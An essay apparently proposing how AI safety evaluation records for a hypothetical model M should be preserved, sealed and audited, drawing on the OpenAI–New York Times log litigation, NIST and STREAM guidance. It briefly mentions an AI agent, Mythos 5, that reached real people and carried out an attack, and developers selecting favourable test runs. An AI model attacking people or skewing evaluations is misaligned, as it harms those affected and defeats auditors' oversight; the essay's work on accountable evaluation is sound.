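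But deletion also makes it impossible to check how serious the failures were. The judge may have labelled a useless answer as harmful, or missed a harmful one among the 490. The testers can instead publish the category and verdict for every request, remove the dangerous text, and restrict access to the full version. Brundage and colleagues recommend something similar for audits, with redacted reports for the public and complete ones for company boards and, in some cases, regulators. They suggest letting a few members of the audit team read especially sensitive material on the company's premises.

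The length of the restriction can depend on the subject. Instructions for exploiting a software flaw lose most of their value to an attacker once users have installed the fix, while a recipe for a poison stays dangerous. If the testers decide that an answer is too dangerous to keep, signed descriptions by two experts who have read it would preserve some of the evidence.

### Personal data and the ChatGPT logs

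Most benchmark records contain little personal data because the testers wrote the requests themselves. Privacy becomes a problem when a test uses real conversations or medical records, or when an AI agent reaches real people, as Mythos 5 did. The best argument for deletion is that nobody should hold personal data longer than they need it, as the lecturer Ryan Kriger argues in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*. The EU's data protection law also gives people a right to have their data erased. That right has exceptions, including for legal duties, legal claims and some research and archiving, so testers do not always have to delete a transcript, but they would need to show that an exception applies. Replacing names with codes helps, but the data remains personal if somebody can reverse the replacement.

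A court can order a company to keep records that it has promised to delete, as happened to OpenAI in the copyright case *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*. The *New York Times* and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of copying, but OpenAI had told users that it would remove deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI did not commit to doing so. On May 13, Wang (2025) ordered the company to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if users had asked for their deletion or privacy laws required it.

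According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order to preserve user data affected the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most API customers. It did not affect the Enterprise and Edu versions, or API customers whose contracts required OpenAI to store nothing. OpenAI argued that the order was far too broad and broke its commitments to users. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported that District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place in June.

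The two sides later agreed to end OpenAI's general duty to save new logs, which stopped on September 26, 2025 under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already saved, except for logs of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving logs from accounts linked to web domains that the publishers had identified. OpenAI said in October that only a small, audited legal and security team could open the saved data.

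For more than four months, many users could delete a chat from their accounts but not from OpenAI's systems. Evaluators can avoid much of this conflict between deletion and retention by storing test records separately from users' chats and telling anyone whose data they use how long they will keep it.

### Trade secrets and lawsuits

A full transcript can reveal system prompts, filters and written reasoning that competitors may want to copy. This is a good reason to restrict access, and companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers under confidentiality agreements. The fear of lawsuits is harder to address, because a confidentiality agreement does not stop a court from demanding a record.

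The publishers in the OpenAI case also demanded chats that the company had kept in the ordinary course of business. They first asked for 120 million, then accepted a sample of 20 million. OpenAI later offered to search the sample and hand over only the chats related to the publishers' works. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Judge Stein upheld an order for the whole sample on January 5, 2026. The court considered the privacy risk acceptable because the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of stored chats, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited how the publishers could use the data.

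Keeping records can help a developer's defence, even though a lawyer could reasonably conclude that it should keep as little as possible. The court had noted that even chats unrelated to the publishers' works might support OpenAI's arguments, and OpenAI has since used the sample in this way. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) describes a brief in which OpenAI said its expert had found 24 verbatim copies in the 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, a rate it could not have calculated without the chats.

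Missing records can also cause a separate dispute. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI for allegedly hiding and destroying evidence (ABC News, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" (World IP Review, *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*). As of November 2, the court had not ruled on the main copyright arguments (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

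Fear of lawsuits could still discourage developers from running tests that might go badly. A voluntary system makes this worse because careful developers create evidence against themselves, which puts them at a disadvantage to careless ones. Requiring all developers to keep their evaluation records would reduce that disadvantage, but only if they were also required to test.

### How a sealed deposit works

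A sealed deposit is a copy held by a third party and opened only to named people or on stated conditions. For M, it could work as follows:

1. The testers collect the whole record, including the ten failures, and add a long random string.
2. They calculate a hash of the record and the string together, and publish it beside the 98% claim.
3. They encrypt both and lodge the encrypted file with a third party, such as an archive or a government institute.
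4. A written agreement states who may open the file and when. It might name a regulator investigating an incident, an auditor renewing a certificate, and any researcher after ten years.
5. The third party logs every opening, with the date, the person, the reason and the files they read.

The random string prevents guessing. A file that contains only the number of refusals out of 500 has just 501 possible versions, so a competitor could hash all of them and see which one matches. Cryptographers call the safer method a commitment. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) writes it as

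com = Commit(m; ρ),

where m is the record, ρ is the random string and com is the value that the testers publish. A good commitment is hiding, which means that com reveals nothing about m, and binding, which means that nobody can feasibly open the same com to a different record.

The agreement also has to settle who holds the decryption key. If only the developer has it, the developer can block an opening or lose the key in a bankruptcy. If only the archive has it, one dishonest employee could read everything. A method published by the cryptographer Adi Shamir in 1979 divides the key so that, for example, any two of three people can recover it. Suppose the key is 42. The testers pick a random number, 17, and calculate

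share(x) = the remainder of (42 + 17x) after division by 97.

The developer gets share(1) = 59, the archive gets share(2) = 76 and the regulator gets share(3) = 93. The archive and the regulator can subtract 76 from 93 to get 17, then subtract 2 × 17 from 76 to get the key, 42. The regulator can therefore open the deposit with the archive's help even if the developer refuses. One share alone is useless, because it fits every key from 0 to 96 equally well. A real key would be far longer.

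Journal archives already use conditional access. CLOCKSS and Portico hold copies of articles that readers normally get from publishers, and open them if a publisher stops supplying a title. CLOCKSS opened its copy of *Graft*, a transplant journal, after the publisher discontinued it. In software escrow, a supplier deposits its source code with an agent, who releases it to a customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program. Some customers pay the agent to check that the deposited code works.

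An AI evaluation deposit would need stricter terms than those for publishers' or software suppliers' deposits. Publishers and software suppliers usually lose little when somebody opens their deposits, but an AI developer may lose a lawsuit. A regulator who is not a party to the original contract may also need the record. The archive should therefore check at the time of deposit that the file decrypts and matches the published hash, and the developer should not be able to veto opening it.

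Like a timestamp, the published hash reveals later changes to the record, but not whether the developer chose a favourable run from several. If M had an independent 97% chance of refusing each request, one run of B would produce 485 refusals on average, but the best of ten would typically have about 490, or 98%. To detect this, an auditor needs a count of the runs from somebody other than the developer. The method that Trask and colleagues tested could provide this count, because the protected system runs code only when both parties approve it, and a developer who has never seen the questions cannot try them elsewhere first.

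## Preservation requirements for safety evaluations

A sealed deposit protects only the records it contains, so M's testers would still have to decide which records to deposit, with whom and for how long. Several organisations have published guidance on what evaluators should record, but none of it covers all three decisions.

### Existing guidance

The US standards agency, NIST, released a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The guide is voluntary and covers automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft advises evaluators to document their settings, track results, and consider reporting item-level results as well as averages. It treats releasing transcripts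 as only an "emerging" practice, but the Princeton researchers consider transcripts essential for judging safety. In transcripts from a customer service benchmark, they found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, which the accuracy scores did not show.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on NIST's draft and asks for more. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The document tells evaluators to keep full logs of both the tested model and the judge, and to record the model version, provider, settings and exact code version. Evaluators should also label each log to distinguish debugging and development runs from the final test, and record the settings they tried and rejected. This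 would cover most of the evaluation record for M, but the document excludes refusal tests from its scope. It also doesn't say how long to keep the records or who should hold them, so testers could follow it and still delete everything a year later.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for how developers report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The criteria include reporting the model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs, the judge and an example question. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent party, whose statement appears in the report.

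Some of these criteria are too loose for a later audit. A report can get full marks for identifying the judge by naming a base model such as GPT-4o and describing any modifications, even though at least three dated snapshots have had that name. STREAM also covers only what is in the report, so a developer could meet all 28 criteria without keeping the logs after publication.

Even so, developers' reports fell well short of the standard. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied it to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before STREAM. Seven of the 23 criteria in the comparison were not even partly met by any of the reports. None included an example question or specified what result would have refuted its conclusions.

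Ku and Siddiqui start from the possibility that the model will be gone when somebody checks. Their Verification-Time Preservation Package is a set of records about one decision in which a model's output mattered, such as whether to approve a payment. It identifies the model, its settings and instructions, and the evidence and policy behind the decision. It also includes hashes, the model's availability and a list of questions that nobody tested. A later claim about the decision has a preserved basis if

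VerifyRecord AND (RecordSufficient OR PreservedCounterfactualEvidence OR (EvaluatorReinstantiable AND PreSpecifiedProtocol)).

The evaluation record must be authentic. It must also contain either the evidence for the claim being checked or, if the claim is about how the model would have behaved under different conditions, an earlier test under those conditions. If it contains neither, the model must still be able to run, and the reviewers must choose their method in advance. For example, saved answers are enough to check the claim that a model refused 490 requests. To find out whether it would have refused the same requests in Swahili, an auditor needs either an earlier Swahili test or the model itself.

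The package's fields describe a single decision, so it would need changes before it could hold a benchmark result with 500 test items, a harness and a judge. The package sets no retention period. Ku and Siddiqui checked the file format on examples but do not report that any organisation has used it.

### Three levels

The requirements below are original proposals, not an existing standard. They take parts of this guidance and add protection against losses that it leaves out, such as dead citations and altered leaderboards. How much testers must keep depends on what relies on the claim:

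| Level | What depends on the claim | Keep the records until | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A research paper | 5 years after publication | Authors and a public repository |
| 2 | A published safety report | 5 years after the model's retirement | Developer and an outside archive |
| 3 | A regulatory or deployment decision | 10 years after the last decision that relied on the claim | Developer and two unconnected archives |

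A deployment decision belongs in level 3 if a different test result would have reversed it. A claim can also move up a level when someone relies on it. For example, M's 98% figure starts at level 2 and moves to level 3 when an auditor bases a certificate on it. The auditor should then notify the archives. The ten-year retention period is as long as the EU's for documents on high-risk AI systems, but it starts at the last decision instead of the product's release.

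### What to keep

"Full" in the table means the whole period for the claim's level. The first six items apply at every level, although the leaderboard export matters only if the claim cites a rank. The change log and the retirement notice start at level 2 because they depend on the provider, and a graduate student cannot force a provider to cooperate. Only level 3 requires stored weights or guaranteed reruns.

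| Item kept | Loss it guards against | Form | Holder | Period | Who may open it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact snapshot and settings | The name leads to another system | Record written before the run, plus reference answers | Testers and archive | Full | Anyone; auditors only for the reference prompts and answers |
| Test items and version | Maintainers change or withdraw the test | Numbered version with a hash | Archive | Full | Anyone, or named auditors if the items are dangerous or still in use |
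| Harness and judge | Software stops working; the judge retires | Code, software image, judge's instructions, a second judge with open weights | Archive | Full | Anyone, unless the instructions reveal secret items |
| All outputs, including failed and discarded runs | Nobody can recount the score; testers pick the best run | Item-level logs and a register of runs | Archive, sealed where necessary | Full, with a review of dangerous answers every three years | Anyone for verdicts; named auditors for sensitive answers |
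| Cited pages | Link rot and content drift | Web archive file and screenshot from the publication day | Independent web archive | Full | Anyone |
| Leaderboard export | The ranking changes or closes | Data file and screenshot from the citation day | Archive | Full | Anyone |
| Change log | The provider changes the system or edits the report | Dated entries for weights, prompts, filters, routing and report text | Provider, with monthly copies to the archive | Full | Anyone for dates and components; regulators for details |
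| Retirement notice | Nobody has time for final tests | Public notice 180 days ahead | Provider and archive | Full | Anyone |
| Weights and serving configuration, or guaranteed reruns (level 3) | New questions that saved answers cannot settle | Encrypted files, or a contract to run them on request | Provider, with hashes in the archives | Full | Regulators and named auditors |

The first requirement is needed because Abraham and Bucknall found that only one of nine providers even partly named the tested snapshot in its safety report. Ristea and Mavroudis could not use OpenAI's fingerprints in place of a snapshot name because the fingerprints changed too often. The settings should include the host, because Amazon's Bedrock service listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic had retired it from its own API. Testers would collect the reference answers by sending 25 harmless private prompts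 ten times each, to give a later auditor enough answers for the statistical test by Gao and colleagues.

The version of the test items used can change what a result appears to show. Reed and colleagues report that OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% on a version of a virology test with one correct option per question. When the models had to select all the correct options, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. If a record gives only the test's name, an auditor might therefore be unable to tell whether the newer model had improved.

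The main evidence for preserving the harness comes from Chu and colleagues, who could run only 12 of 31 safety benchmarks without modification. Saving an image of the software environment would prevent some of these failures. The judge model needs a backup because a provider can retire a hosted judge as quickly as the model being evaluated. If a second judge with downloadable weights scores the same answers on the same day, a later auditor can at least reproduce that judge's scores. People should also score a sample of the answers to show how reliable both judges are.

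The log should include the judge's explanations, but auditors shouldn't read much into changes in wording. In Siddiqui's repeated runs, the decision rarely changed, but the exact wording of the explanation varied in 40 of 100 model-case combinations for the Llama models and 24 of 100 for the GPT-OSS models.

The evidence for keeping model outputs is the most direct, because Kozłowski, Ku and others used saved outputs to correct published results without querying a model again. Keeping failed and discarded runs is meant to expose selective reporting of results, as in Meta's private testing before the Llama 4 release.

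Saving a copy of each cited page on the day of publication would have prevented most of the reference rot that researchers counted in court opinions and science journals. Leaderboards need saved copies too, because entries can be removed without notice, as happened at Chatbot Arena, and whole sites can close, as Papers with Code did.

The change log would include system prompts, classifiers and routers, because users can notice changes to these even when the weights stay the same. The log would also let outsiders confirm changes they can now only suspect from a model's answers. At level 3, the provider should store the old version of a component whenever it logs a replacement.

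A retirement notice is useful only if testers do something with it. OpenAI gave Codex users three days, which is hardly enough to design a test. With 180 days, M's testers could try variations that a later dispute might turn on, using the paired method that Ku and Siddiqui recommend. Suppose they send each of B's 500 requests once as written and once inside a fictional story. M refuses 30 requests as written but answers them in the story, and does the reverse for 5. The refusal rate is therefore lower in the story by

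(30 − 5) / 500 = 5 percentage points.

The standard error is √(30 + 5 − 25²/500) / 500, or about 1.2 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.7 to 7.3 points. Under Ku and Siddiqui's rule, the finding counts only if the testers fixed their method beforehand, the interval excludes zero, and its lower end exceeds a threshold of practical importance. This finding would pass a threshold of 2 points but not one of 3.

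No set of final tests can cover every question that might come up later. Investigators needed to run Mythos 5 again to learn why a mistaken belief could not fully explain its attack. But keeping a very large model on standby for ten years would cost roughly 600 times as much as storing its weights, so even level 3 requires only that the provider be able to load M on request.

### How well the evidence supports each requirement

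The evidence is strongest for copying cited pages, because independent counts of millions of links found heavy losses. There is also strong evidence for recording snapshots and settings, from document audits, statistical tests and a collection of about 100,000 scores, nearly all of which lacked a basic setting. Fewer studies support keeping outputs, but they show the benefit directly.

The evidence for preserving software images is weaker because the sample of 31 benchmarks was small and nobody compared them with archived versions. The case for leaderboard exports is based on prominent examples, and the rate of loss is unknown. The census supporting the retirement notice covered only 22 models, though a count of biomedical papers found the same problem on a larger scale.

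The retention periods, the boundaries between levels, the 180-day figure and the requirement to keep weights are all matters of judgement. The experiments with replacement models show that a substitute can give misleading results, but they don't show how often a regulator would need the original model badly enough to justify storing it.

### A yearly retrieval test

An archive can pass every hash check and still hold unusable records, so an outsider should test a random sample of old claims each year by trying to recompute the published figures from the archive alone. The archive would first finalize its list of claims for the year. A public random number, such as a later lottery result, would then select the sample, so that no developer could prepare only the records that the outsider will open.

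For M, the outsider would start from the citation in the safety report, retrieve the deposit, check its hashes and open the files. They would count the refusals in the saved verdicts to see whether there are 490, then rescore the answers with the second judge. The original testers could help only after the outsider had recorded a first result. The archive would give the testers a chance to object, then publish the result as a match, a different figure, an incomplete record or a missing record. If the records were sealed, the outsider would have to be someone the deposit agreement allows to read them.

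A small sample can reveal widespread failure but not rare faults. If 10% of an archive's records are unusable, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one. If 2% are unusable, the chance is only 45%. When n independent checks all succeed, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard margin of error for proportions, has an upper limit for the failure rate of

3.84 / (n + 3.84).

For 30 checks this is about 11%, so a perfect result would still be compatible with one bad record in nine.

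Ku's check of Siddiqui's data shows that such a test can find errors even in a well-kept deposit. The main figures came out the same, but Ku corrected the mislabelled pairs of models and a statement that the decision had stayed the same in all 24 GPT-OSS cases where the explanation varied. It had stayed the same in only 22. A description file in the deposit also still cited the identifier of an earlier version. One successful check doesn't establish that a yearly programme is worth its cost, so the schedule and the sample size are also judgements.

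### The 98% claim over ten years

Suppose the developer publishes the 98% figure for M, an auditor soon bases a four-year certificate on it, and M stays in service for three years, which is longer than the median in Siddiqui's census but within its range. The comparison assumes that, without the requirements, only the current edition of the report survives.

| Time | Event | Without the requirements | With the requirements |
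|---|---|---|---|
| Month 9 | The provider replaces a safety filter | Outsiders don't know | The change log has a dated entry |
| Year 2 | An auditor reruns B and gets 91% | Several explanations remain possible | The records point to the filter |
| Year 3 | M retires | Testing stops without preparation | Testers have run final tests, and the provider stores M |
| Year 4 | The product's certificate needs renewal | The auditor has only the old figure | The auditor can see that the product has moved to a successor, which needs its own test |
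| Year 6 | A customer sues over the 98% figure | The report's address shows a later edition | The court receives a dated copy with a matching hash |
| Year 8 | A regulator investigates poison instructions that M gave a user in year 2 | The average does not separate poisons from other subjects | The regulator can read the relevant answers and rerun M |

In year 2, the auditor compares M's answers to the 25 private prompts with the saved ones and finds no detectable difference, so the weights are probably the same. The original logs show that the old filter had blocked 35 of the requests that M now answers, which accounts for the whole drop from 490 refusals to 455. The auditor can conclude that the published figure was correct for the tested configuration, but that the name "M" now refers to a different one. The developer should give its customers a new figure for the current configuration.

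In year 8, the item-level data shows that 40 of B's requests were about poisons and that all ten of M's failures were among them, so M's refusal rate for poisons was 75%. The provider loads the stored weights with the filter listed in the change log for the day of the incident. The regulator then sends the user's exact wording 157 times. If M refuses every time, the upper limit for its rate of answering is just under 2.4%, assuming the repeats are independent. After 30 refusals in a row, the limit would still be about 11%.

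The evaluation record still can't prove what M told this user. Proving that requires the conversation log, which the company may have lawfully deleted years earlier.

### Objections

A developer could run B ten times and deposit only the best run. To prevent this, testers would register every run with an outside party before starting it, and that party would compare the register with the provider's count of requests. Ten runs of B produce 5,000 requests, so a developer that deposited only 500 answers would have to explain the difference. This check fails when a developer tests its own model on its own machines, because nobody else has the request count. At level 3, an outsider should therefore start or observe the runs.

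Extra runs can be legitimate. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using 70% to 80% of test items to tune prompts and settings, and only the rest for the published result. If B followed this suggestion, its final score would come from 100 to 150 requests, after many trial runs on the other items. Labeling each run with its purpose would help an auditor tell such trials from failed tests that the developer wanted to hide.

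Critics could also object that the requirements would produce paperwork that nobody reads. The retrieval test requires somebody to read part of it, but checks only whether the record supports the score. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can meet their standard even if the evaluation behind it is badly flawed, and the same would be true of these requirements. A perfectly preserved test with 500 easy requests would still provide little evidence of M's safety. For this reason, Level 1 should require little work and consist mostly of files that the harness writes automatically.

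Developers have a reason to lose evidence that could be used against them, so no level leaves them with the only copy. Ku and Siddiqui add that an archive with a separate company name is not independent if the developer controls its staff or signing keys, and any check by such an archive should be labeled "non-independent". The weights stay with the provider because an outside copy would increase the risk of theft. The archives' hashes would reveal a substitution but could not restore deleted files, a weakness at level 3 that only penalties for deletion could reduce.

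Level 3 calls for two archives with different owners, funding and storage providers, preferably in different countries, because relying on a single archive would recreate the problem the deposits are supposed to solve. Each archive should check its files every year and use the other's copy to repair any damage. Levels 1 and 2 are cheaper but riskier, since the second copy stays with the authors or the developer.

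Some records will stop being useful, and personal data or recipes for poisons can do harm for as long as anyone stores them. The archive should therefore delete records by default when the retention period ends, or earlier if a three-year review finds that a dangerous answer is no longer valuable enough as evidence. It would keep the hash, a short description, the reason for the deletion and the results of past retrieval tests. If a certificate, lawsuit or investigation still depends on the claim when the period ends, the archive would postpone the deletion until the matter closes.
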